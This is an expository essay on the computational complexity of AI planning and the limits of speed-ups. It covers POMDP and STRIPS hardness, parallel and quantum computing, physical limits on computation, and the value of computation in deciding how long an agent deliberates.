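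This result is less damaging if later rewards count for less, for example if each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) points out that existing algorithms can then stop once their policy is within a chosen margin of the best. They still cannot always determine whether the best value exceeds a threshold, because it might equal the threshold exactly. As with AIXI, allowing a small margin of error can make an impossible problem solvable, though only with a very large amount of computation.

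Bernstein and colleagues studied planning for two or more agents that share a goal but see different things, such as robots in a football team. This problem is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes in exponential time. NEXP is known to differ from P, so again no polynomial-time program can solve the problem.

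Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles, under rules about which tiles may touch. Thirty bits are enough to specify a board with a billion squares on each side. In the corresponding planning problem, each of two robots privately learns the position of one random square and must name a tile for it. The robots can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answers come from the same valid tiling, so they must agree beforehand on tiles for all 10^18 squares, even though the number of steps in the task grows only with the number of bits.

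Planning is difficult here because each robot has its own information. Bernstein and colleagues mention a tractable algorithm from 1982 for agents that share what they know at every step. For some teams, a radio link might therefore reduce planning time more than any new processor would.

Among the still harder combinations Helmert and Röger list is planning with a compact description, uncertain results and hidden states. It is complete for 2-EXP, where the time limit has the form 2^(2^p(n)). A program that took 2^(2^n) steps would need a machine about four billion times faster to handle six variables in the same time as five.

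### Structure in real problems

Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, acknowledge that many AI researchers find complexity results disappointing or irrelevant. Few people want to solve planning problems that simulate a Turing machine. Most of the standard test problems for planning programs are NP-complete or easier, and many programs do well on them.

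Very long plans explain part of this gap. Bäckström and Jonsson proposed counting the plan's permitted length as part of the input size, so a request for a plan of up to a million steps counts as an input of a million symbols. By this measure, planning with simple actions is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. A robot that delivers ten parcels doesn't need a plan with 2^30 steps, so NP-completeness describes its problem better.

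Bylander also found several restricted kinds of planning that a program can solve in polynomial time. In one, preconditions can only require conditions to be true, and each action changes a single condition. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem is of this kind. The program can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works, but it often uses more moves than necessary, and finding the shortest plan for blocks is NP-hard. The example supports Simon's case for satisficing, since an acceptable plan is probably much easier to find than the best one.

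However, relaxing the restrictions slightly can make planning hard again. In 2014, Anders Jonsson and colleagues proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and one effect, contrary to Bylander's conjecture. The case of one precondition and one effect is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, searched for the problems of this kind that need the longest plans. With five variables, no problem needs more than 29 actions, and with six the maximum is 39. Checking the six-variable maximum took about two weeks on one processor core. These results suggest that plans under this restriction stay fairly short, but two data points are too few to establish how plan length grows with the number of variables.

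Another question is whether planning is easy when the plan is short. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some program solves it in f(L) × n^c steps, where L is the length of the plan, n is the size of the input, f is any function and c is a constant. For example, with a ten-step plan and an input of size 1,000, a program that takes 2^L × n² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes n^L steps needs 10^30. On a machine a thousand times faster, the first program could handle an input about 32 times larger for plans of the same length.

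Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013), in *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning*, found that the only restrictions of Bylander's that allow such programs are those in which actions have no preconditions and at most two effects. With even one precondition per action, such a program probably doesn't exist. Short plans alone therefore don't make planning easy, and a designer has to find some further structure in the task.

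Typical problems may still be much easier than the worst ones. Bylander cites evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and he found that most STRIPS problems are easy if they are drawn at random in certain ways. Such results depend on how the problems arise. Office deliveries, for example, are not random and could be easier or harder than random problems. Test problems are also a biased sample, since researchers have little use for a benchmark that no program can solve.

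As the objection says, "PSPACE-complete" tells us little about a particular robot's workload. But most of the gain then comes from better programs, because a program has to be designed to exploit structure. A faster chip also helps more once a programmer has found such a method. If the method takes n³ steps, a thousandfold speed-up allows a problem ten times larger, which it would not do for a tree search.

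### Accepting a good enough plan

Perhaps the planner doesn't need the best plan. If 90% of the best possible reward is enough, the work might become manageable.

Lusena and colleagues proved that, for POMDPs in general, no polynomial-time program can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward, not even 1%, unless P = NP (or P = PSPACE, for policies that use the whole history of observations). For policies that always respond to the same observation with the same action, even guaranteeing a result at least as good as the average policy's in polynomial time would imply P = NP.

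The argument starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete puzzle with yes/no variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The aim is to choose values that satisfy every clause. In the matching POMDP, the agent goes through the clauses and repeatedly chooses a value for a variable. It sees the variable but not the clause, so its policy must give that variable the same value every time. The agent earns 200 points if the values satisfy every clause and 1 point otherwise.

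Suppose a program guarantees a policy that earns at least 1% of the best reward. If the puzzle has a solution, the best reward is 200 points, so the program's policy must earn at least 2. Only a policy that solves the puzzle earns more than 1 point, so a program with even this very weak guarantee would solve every 3SAT puzzle. With a larger prize, the same argument applies to a guarantee of a smaller fraction.

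The proof relies on all-or-nothing rewards, which many real tasks don't have. A robot that takes a slightly longer route still delivers the coffee. Lusena and colleagues mention that other researchers found good approximations for a class of POMDPs with a fixed limit on how many states look alike. They also emphasize that fast programs may come close to the best policy on many problems. But if the usual beliefs about complexity are right, a designer can't guarantee both speed and quality for all POMDPs. For compactly described MDPs, this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproven belief, because Lusena and colleagues proved that even coming within a fixed number of points of the best reward is EXP-hard.

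The same issue arises in psychology. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that psychologists cannot rescue an intractable model of the mind just by saying that the brain approximates it. For many such models, approximation is also intractable. They recommended identifying the restrictions on the input that make the computation feasible.

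Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) give a more encouraging result in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, the algorithm tries each action C times in the simulator. It repeats this from every resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards through this tree, averaging the results of each action and taking the best action at each point, until it chooses an action for the current state.

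With a actions, the computation required is of order (aC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The parcel robot could use the algorithm without listing its 6 × 10^18 states, and an agent with infinitely many states could use it too. This works because the algorithm needs only a good estimate of each action's average result, which a modest sample can provide, rather than the probability of every next state.

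But the number of simulated steps grows exponentially with the horizon, and the guaranteed version needs far more of them than any computer could run. Suppose the agent has four actions, rewards are at most 1 per step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The largest possible total is then 10. To guarantee a result within 1 point of the best, the theorem requires a horizon of 79 steps and about 57 billion samples of each action, for a total of roughly 10^897 simulated steps. A thousandfold speed-up would extend the horizon by about a quarter of a step.

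Much of that number comes from a cautious proof. A practical program would use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels of the tree, which reduces the running time to about its square root. Like ideal pruning in chess, this doubles the extra depth gained from a faster machine.

They also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth if it has only a simulator. In a tree H steps deep, with two branches at every point and a single reward at the end of one path, nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the algorithm has to try on the order of 2^H paths to find it. To do better, it needs some information about where rewards are likely to be.

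### Computing in advance

Experience can provide such information. A chess program can learn to estimate who is winning without searching to the end of the game, and a robot can learn a policy that picks an action almost immediately. In both cases, the machine does much of the computation before it has to decide. The simple rule that Simon and his colleagues derived for factories saved work in the same way.

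Estimating the value of the states at the end of the search tree can save a great deal of computation. Kearns and colleagues note that their algorithm can use such estimates instead of counting those states as zero. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an error in the estimates also shrinks to 0.9 times its size with every step back towards the present. Making the estimates ten times more accurate therefore improves the guarantee by as much as looking 22 steps further. For a robot with four options and no chance events, searching those 22 steps would multiply the work by about 2 × 10^13, a factor that no new chip has come close to matching.

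The training itself still takes computation. If it takes 10^20 operations and then saves 10^12 operations on every decision, it saves as much computation as it used after 100 million decisions. One robot that makes 200 decisions a day would need almost 1,400 years to make that many, but a fleet of 10,000 such robots would need only 50 days. Learning in advance is therefore worthwhile when many similar decisions lie ahead, but not for a task that comes up once.

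There is also a limit on what any amount of training can achieve. A table listing the right action for every state of a problem with 30 yes/no variables has over a billion entries. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers set during training) can be much smaller than the table if the right actions follow some pattern. To handle planning in general, the network would have to stay small for all problems.

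Suppose that for each problem size, a program of polynomial size and running time could tell whether any STRIPS problem of that size has a plan. A theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 implies that PSPACE would then equal a class only slightly above NP, however long it took to produce the programs. Few researchers believe that PSPACE is that small. So even unlimited training probably can't produce a compact planner that is fast and always right. It can produce one that is fast and usually right on the kinds of problems it trained on, which is enough for many purposes.

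### What holds for a class and what holds for a single task

None of these results shows that any particular task is infeasible. Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows across infinitely many problems, whereas a single task has a fixed size. If the office robot has to compare all 1.1 trillion twenty-move routes and can check a billion a second, it needs about 18 minutes. A machine a thousand times faster needs about one second, which practically removes the delay for that task.

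Bylander argues that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, since "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". His argument holds for a creature that solves every problem in an intractable class, but people and animals solve only some of the problems they meet. Bylander accepts theories on which they solve most problems efficiently and fail on the rest.

Despite all three objections, it remains true that if a class of problems has no polynomial-time program, no speed-up, however large, can guarantee a fixed percentage increase in solvable problem size at every size. Suppose that some speed-up k always doubled the size of problem a program could solve in a given time. Doubling the size would then multiply the running time by at most k, and doubling it j times would multiply the running time by at most k^j. This is polynomial growth, because the problem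 is then 2^j times larger and k^j = (2^j)^(log₂ k). The same reasoning works for any fixed percentage increase.

This conclusion is proven for compactly described MDPs and for teams of agents with separate information. For STRIPS planning and finite-horizon POMDPs, it depends on P ≠ PSPACE. It applies to programs that solve every problem in the class, so it may not apply to a program that fails on some of them or handles only problems with a helpful structure. For a program that takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold speed-up raises the limit from 30 variables to 40, an increase of a third. The next thousandfold speed-up raises it to 50, an increase of a quarter. Once the program can handle 300 variables, the same speed-up adds about 3%.

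## Parallel processors, serial steps and physical limits

So far, the speed-up factor k has stood for a machine that runs every step of a program k times faster. A manufacturer can also make a computer faster by adding processors, but this helps only if the program has work they can do at the same time. A more ambitious option is to build a different kind of machine, such as a quantum computer.

### Adding processors

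In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do. Suppose that a fraction s of a program's running time consists of steps that must happen one after another, and that N processors share the rest equally. The speed-up is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose the office robot spends ten seconds on a decision, with half a second spent updating its map and nine and a half seconds scoring routes. Routes can be scored independently, so ten processors can each score a tenth of them. The decision then takes 1.45 seconds, which is 6.9 times faster. With 1,000 processors it takes 0.51 seconds, which is 19.6 times faster. The map update still takes half a second however many processors there are, so the speed-up never exceeds 20.

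John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people usually buy more processors to solve larger problems rather than to finish the old ones sooner. If the robot still takes ten seconds to plan, 1,000 processors let it score about 1,000 times as many routes, and Amdahl's half second of serial work hardly matters. But the number of routes grows exponentially with the horizon, so the robot can plan only about five moves further ahead. In this kind of search, extra processors extend the horizon nearly as much as a faster chip would, but both gains are small.

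### Problems that resist parallel computing

Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. One processor takes about a million steps to add up a million numbers. Half a million processors can add them in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds.

The class NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve with a polynomial number of processors in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the size of the input. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

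The most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if an efficient parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. A single processor can work through the gates in order, but each gate may need the output of the one before it, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

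Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for an MDP is P-complete, even when the input lists every state. Extra processors therefore probably can't speed it up much in general. They also proved that parallel computers can solve the problem very fast if each action in a given state always has the same result.

The robot's map shows why chance matters so much. If actions always work, a program can start with a table of the best one-move route between each pair of the 50 locations. To find the best two-move route between two locations, it tries every location as the midpoint. It then joins two-move routes into four-move routes, and keeps doubling the length until it reaches 1,024 moves after ten rounds. Each round takes 125,000 additions, which separate processors can do at the same time.

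When chance affects where the robot moves, it may end up at any of several midpoints, and its best next action depends on which one. The usual method therefore works backwards. It computes how much each location is worth with one move left, uses those values to compute the values with two moves left, and continues for 1,024 rounds. Processors can share the work within a round, but no round can start until the previous one ends.

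None of this matters much for a problem this small. With four actions and two possible results of each, the calculation takes about 400,000 multiplications, which the robot's old chip could do in a few thousandths of a second. P-complete problems are in P, so a single processor can often solve them in a reasonable time.

An approximate answer may also need fewer rounds. If each step's reward again counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, 66 rounds reduce the error in the values to less than a thousandth of its original size, however many states there are.

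### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Machine learning has relied heavily on parallel computing. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose that more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, and that progress on them requires more sequential steps. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the complexity class NC, which they refer to as TC.

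Predicting how a group of objects will move and collide may require computing the steps in order. Physicists have shown that an arrangement of billiard balls and walls can imitate any computer, so a program that could predict every such system without simulating it step by step would also provide a shortcut for computation in general. This matters for planning because a planner has to predict the results of its actions. Extra processors let it compare more plans at once, but they may not let it follow any one plan further ahead in the same time.

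Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about sequential decisions. They invented a game in which an agent sees two circuits, one of them a simple chain of gates, and chooses a gate from one circuit. The other circuit then disappears, and the agent can keep choosing gates from the remaining one. The reward is zero if any chosen gate outputs 0. Otherwise, it is the depth of the deepest chosen gate, which is the number of gates on the longest path from the inputs to that gate.

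The agent's first choice shows which circuit it expects to have the deeper gate with an output of 1. An examiner could therefore set a 1,000-gate circuit against chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gates, all at the same time. The point where the agent's preference switches would give a rough estimate of the depth of the circuit's deepest gate with an output of 1. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that computing even a rough estimate of this depth is P-complete. So unless NC equals P, for every efficiently parallel decision rule and every fraction of the best reward, however small, there is a game in which the rule earns less than that fraction.

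Although nothing in the game is random, the theorem is consistent with Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result about actions that always work, because their result assumes that the input lists every state. In the circuit game, a state is a set of chosen gates, so a 1,000-gate circuit has 2^1,000 states.

The distinction between serial and parallel steps helps explain why language models do better on some problems when they write out their reasoning. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that process all the text they are given through a fixed number of layers. In Liu and colleagues' example, a transformer with 96 layers processes a training text of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) in 96 serial steps. Generating that many tokens takes 3,145,728 serial steps, because each token depends on those before it and the model must run all its layers again for each one.

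In theory this extra depth makes a large difference. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a small part of NC in a single pass, but one allowed to write a polynomial number of reasoning tokens can solve any problem in P. These results concern what a network could do with the right weights, which training may not find. Repeating steps also does not guarantee much more serial depth. Liu and colleagues proved that diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other output over many steps, usually gain only a constant amount of serial depth if the output has a fixed size.

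The experimental evidence fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. In tests by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. But voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, since the separate chains can't share what they find. In experiments on simulated robots, doubling a network's depth helped more on one walking task than making it 16 times wider. That could also be because the deeper network was easier to train.

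Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested networks on short programs whose instructions could jump forward, so determining whether an instruction would run required working through the earlier ones. Transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as the programs needed more serial steps. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, handled much longer programs despite having only one layer. Keiblinger designed the task to require serial steps, so the results do not show how often ordinary work requires them.

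Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument:

- It assumes that P is larger than NC.
- It concerns the worst cases. A parallel program may handle most of the cases that come up in practice.
- An approximate parallel solution may be good enough, although in the circuit game even a rough approximation is hard.
- For problems harder than P, the main obstacle is usually the exponential amount of computation and not the order in which it happens.

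This last limit applies to much of planning. A planner that has to compare a trillion routes can divide them among a million processors, but looking twice as far ahead would mean comparing a trillion trillion routes.

A designer can also do the serial work beforehand. Liu and colleagues mention that a slow, serial training process might find a good policy that a fast, parallel network can then carry out.

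### Faster clocks, distance and heat

A faster clock speeds up serial steps as well as parallel ones. But a signal cannot travel faster than light, so the length of a clock cycle limits how far information can travel in that cycle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the example of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, which runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Light travels 16 centimetres in one of those cycles.

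If the H100's clock ran a thousand times faster, light would travel only 0.16 millimetres per cycle. The chip is nearly 3 centimetres across, so a signal would need more than 170 cycles to cross it. A smaller chip would shorten the distance, but packing the same circuits into less space makes them harder to cool.

Some of that heat is unavoidable in ordinary computers. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the speed-up factor). At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine that reached Landauer's limit could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second on one watt.

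Erasing information produces heat because the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. If a memory cell held either 0 or 1 and now always holds 0, the difference must have gone somewhere else, either into another part of the computer's memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which computing does not always require. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because it is reversible, meaning that its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations. In principle, a planner could therefore examine any number of routes without having to release Landauer's minimum heat at each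 operation, though the search would still take time and correcting errors would still release heat.

Existing chips are not reversible. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become, based on the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, but it is very uncertain, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. Chips released since 2023 have already achieved some of this improvement.

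According to Ho and colleagues, efficiency has recently doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. With the same energy per decision, the office robot could then look about four moves further ahead, and a chess program without pruning could look 1.5 half-moves further.

The same estimate implies a minimum price for computing. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chips were free, users would still have to pay for electricity, and this minimum would fall only if energy became much cheaper.

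### The most that a kilogram could compute

Something better might replace conventional chips, so physicists have also looked for limits that apply to any computer. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics and the energy contained in matter to derive a limit of roughly 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. According to *Modified Planck units* (2017), however, he ignored the size of the processor and the time signals take to cross it. Others criticized him for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

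In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on computer speed from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. The theorem states that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

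Nobody knows how to build such a computer. All its mass would have to become energy, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

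Lloyd's limit is the same however the energy is divided among gates, because doubling the number of gates halves the energy and speed of each. In a one-litre version of the computer, each of about 10^31 bits could change 10^19 times a second, but a bit could change about 10^10 times while light crossed from one side to the other. If every step of a calculation needed a signal from the far side, the computer could do only about 3 billion steps a second, close to the clock speed of an ordinary laptop today. A smaller version could do more of these steps a second, and Lloyd extends the analysis to a computer compressed into a black hole.

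A tree search is mostly parallel, so it can use the full speed of Lloyd's computer, which is about 5 × 10^32 times faster than a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second. By the formula log k / log b, this speed-up lets the office robot plan 54 more moves ahead and a chess program without pruning search 21 more half-moves.

### Chess and truth tables at the limit

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that a tree of chess games of typical length has about 10^120 final positions. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a similar example, in which someone uses a truth table to check whether their beliefs are consistent. The table has one line for each combination of true and false, so 138 logically independent propositions require 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Cherniak imagined a machine that checks each line in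 the time light takes to cross a proton. It would not finish in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe.

Cherniak's machine checks one line at a time, while Lloyd's computer could check a huge number at once. The table generously assumes that Lloyd's computer needs only one operation per line or position.

| Task | Operations | Time on Lloyd's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
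| Truth table for 138 propositions | 3.5 × 10^41 | Less than a billionth of a second |
| Chess tree with ideal pruning | 2 × 10^60 | About 120 years |
| Truth table for 300 propositions | 2 × 10^90 | About 10^32 years |
| Full chess tree | 10^120 | About 6 × 10^61 years |

Lloyd's computer makes Cherniak's number out of date but barely weakens his argument. In the same 20 billion years, it could check 227 propositions instead of 137, and people have far more beliefs than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* goes further, noting that a binary number with 250 digits can exceed the age of the universe measured in Planck times (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds each).

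Energy would be a problem too. If an ordinary, irreversible machine erased just one bit for each line of Cherniak's table, Landauer's limit implies that it would release about 10^21 joules of heat, more than all the energy people use worldwide in a year.

However, a truth table is a poor way to check consistency. Modern programs rule out huge blocks of lines at once and often solve practical problems with many thousands of variables. No known program is fast in every case, but Cherniak's figures give only the time needed to check a truth table. In chess, too, the time depends on the method. On Lloyd's computer, ideal pruning cuts it from 6 × 10^61 years to 120 years, a far larger speedup than moving from today's machines to Lloyd's computer would give.

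Keeping a record of positions would save even more time, since many games pass through the same ones. Shannon estimated that there are around 10^43 possible chess positions, which Lloyd's computer could run through in a fraction of a second. But even at one bit per position, the record would need about 500 billion times the computer's memory of about 2 × 10^31 bits.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can work on a combination of many possible answers at once, but a measurement at the end gives only one of them. If it simply scored every route and then measured the result, it would get the score of a random route. A useful quantum program has to make the right answer more likely before the measurement.

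Lov Grover found a way to do this in 1996. Each of N routes has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will give that route. At first, every amplitude is 1/√N. Suppose that exactly one route reaches the goal:

1. The computer tests the routes in combination and reverses the sign of the successful route's amplitude.
2. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that one below the average ends up equally far above it. This raises the successful route's amplitude by about 2/√N and slightly lowers the others.
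3. It repeats both steps about (π/4)√N times, until the successful route's amplitude is close to 1, and then takes the measurement.

For the robot's 1,048,576 ten-move routes, this takes about 804 rounds. An ordinary computer testing routes in random order would need about 524,000 tests on average.

Quantum search of a tree with b^d routes takes about b^(d/2) rounds, compared with b^d tests on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer that could do as many rounds as an ordinary computer does tests would reach about twice the depth. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum program can do fundamentally better if it can only test candidate answers. Doubling the depth is still a much better kind of gain than a faster chip offers, as it was with ideal pruning in chess.

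In practice the advantage would be smaller. Each round must test routes using quantum operations, which are much slower than ordinary ones on current machines. If a quantum round took a million times as long as an ordinary test, Grover's method would be faster only above about 2.5 trillion routes, or a horizon of roughly 21 moves. The rounds also have to happen in order, so a hundred quantum computers, each searching a hundredth of the routes, would finish only ten times faster than one.

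A quantum search that treats the routes as an unordered list also makes no use of the problem's structure. The program that records which of the 50 locations it has visited checks only 200 moves, fewer than Grover's 804 rounds. Quantum computers have much larger advantages on some problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers. But nobody has found a fast quantum program for NP-complete problems, let alone for PSPACE-complete planning, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

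### Hypercomputers

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though perhaps very slowly, so quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems. A machine that could solve one, such as determining whether any given program ever finishes, would be a hypercomputer.

One imaginary machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It can determine whether a program finishes by running it for two seconds and checking whether it has stopped. Such a machine would remove computation time as an obstacle to planning, since it could search a tree of any finite depth in two seconds.

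Lloyd's limit rules this design out for any machine with finite energy. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so it needs at least twice as much energy. With the energy of one kilogram, the machine could complete 169 steps before the next one would exceed the limit. Other proposals require, for example, storing a number with infinitely many exact digits or sending a computer through an unusual region of spacetime. No one has shown that any of them is physically possible.

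A machine that could determine whether any given program finishes could solve some planning problems that are undecidable for ordinary computers, but not all of them. It could determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, because a program can test longer and longer plans until it finds one that qualifies, and the machine would only have to determine whether that search ever ends. It could also find an action within a small margin of the best, but it could not always compute the exact action AIXI would take. Such a machine can compute only what an ordinary program's successive guesses would eventually settle on, and Leike and Hutter showed that this does not always include AIXI's exact action.

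## How long an agent should think before acting

Any machine people can build takes time to plan, and the world usually changes while it does. An agent therefore has to decide how long to think as well as what to do. The office robot that missed its lift after comparing routes for ten seconds would have done better to stop after five, even with the comparison unfinished.

### Type II rationality

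In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called "type I", from "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Good discussed chess as an application. A program that examines positions one at a time must keep choosing which position to examine next and when to stop and move. If it has a fixed time for each move, it is type II rational when it carries out the series of examinations that leads to the best move among those that fit into that time.

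Russell and Subramanian call the same standard metalevel rationality. Choosing a route is the robot's object-level problem, and choosing which routes to evaluate is its metalevel problem. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations and an action that those computations select. If the computations didn't have to select the action, the best combination would always be to compute nothing and happen to do the right thing.

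Solving the metalevel problem also takes time, and is often harder than solving the object-level problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore judged whole programs instead of single decisions.

### The value of a computation

Deciding whether to think longer is like deciding whether to buy information. In 1966, Ronald Howard showed how to calculate what a decision-maker should pay for a fact about the world, and two years later James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of thinking as internal information. The robot learns nothing new about the building by evaluating routes, but doing so can change its estimates and lead it to a better choice.

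Good is also known for the principle that a rational agent never turns down free information. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler gives the traditional defence, that the information in apparent exceptions isn't really free. If the same holds for thinking, the only reason for an agent with a correct model of the world to stop is that thinking uses time or other resources.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a working rule around 1990 and used it to control a program that plays Othello. In its simplest form, which looks only one computation ahead, the rule is:

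value of computation = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(after)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(now) − p

- μᵢ is the expected utility of action i, given the results so far.
- E is the average over the possible results of the computation.
- p is the price of the computation, including the harm done by the delay.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that fits the office robot. Suppose route A is worth either 1.5 or −1.5, route B is worth either 1.75 or 0.25, and both values of each route are equally likely. Route C is worth 0. The robot can compute the true value of A or of B, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from the value it gains.

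If the robot acts immediately, it takes B, which is worth 1 on average. If it computes A's value first, half the time it finds that A is worth 1.5 and switches to it. Otherwise it keeps B. This raises its average reward to 1.25, a gain of 0.25. Subtracting 0.2 for the computation leaves a value of 0.05. Computing B's value is worth −0.2 because it wouldn't change the robot's choice. Even if B turned out to be worth only 0.25, it would still look better than the alternatives.

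But looking only one computation ahead undervalues computing B, because if B turns out to be worth 0.25, computing A becomes worthwhile. With this possibility included, computing B first is worth 0.0125 more than acting immediately. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition, which therefore assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way after the computation, and subtracts the cost of everything it goes on to compute. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

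Which route the robot should examine first also depends on the alternatives. If C were worth 1 instead of 0, the robot should examine B first, even if A and B stayed the same. The robot therefore can't choose correctly by giving each route a score based on that route alone.

Hay and colleagues proved several results about when to stop:

- The one-step rule never computes when it should stop, but it often stops too early, because changing the agent's mind may take more than one computation.
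- On average, an optimal agent performs at most V/p computations, where V is what it would gain from learning all the true utilities for free. In the example, V is 0.3125, so the limit is about 1.6 computations.
- In a single case, an optimal agent may spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose it is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it simulates the uncertain option. If successes and failures cancel out, the agent is as undecided as it was at the start, so it has the same reason to continue, whatever it has already spent. Long runs of this kind are exponentially unlikely.

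If delay is the only cost of computation, at c per second, a machine that is k times faster divides p by k. The limit on the number of computations, V/p, then rises by a factor of k, but an optimal agent still spends at most V/c seconds thinking on average.

Faster computation can make the metalevel problem harder to solve. Hay and colleagues considered a choice between a known option and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by p. When p is 0.001, an optimal agent stops after at most 247 simulations. A program can work out the optimal policy in a number of steps of order 1/p². A machine k times faster divides p by k, which multiplies the number of steps by k². Since the machine runs each step k times faster, working out the policy could take k times as long overall.

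According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, finding the optimal series of computations is generally infeasible, but some metareasoning still does better than none. Hay and colleagues tested approximate value-of-computation rules in the game of Go, and these performed better than UCB1, a rule many programs used to choose which moves to simulate. UCB1's inventors designed it for problems like choosing between slot machines, where each trial of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCB1 avoids unpromising moves too much. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

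### Anytime algorithms

An agent can stop thinking at any moment only if it always has an answer ready. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described anytime algorithms, which can stop whenever the agent needs an answer and give better answers the longer they run. Eric Horvitz had described similar "flexible" algorithms a year earlier.

Game programs often use an anytime method called iterative deepening. The program searches one move ahead and notes the best move, then starts again and searches two moves ahead, then three, and so on. If time runs out, it plays the best move from the last search it finished. With four options at each step, the shallower searches together add only about a third to the work of the deepest one.

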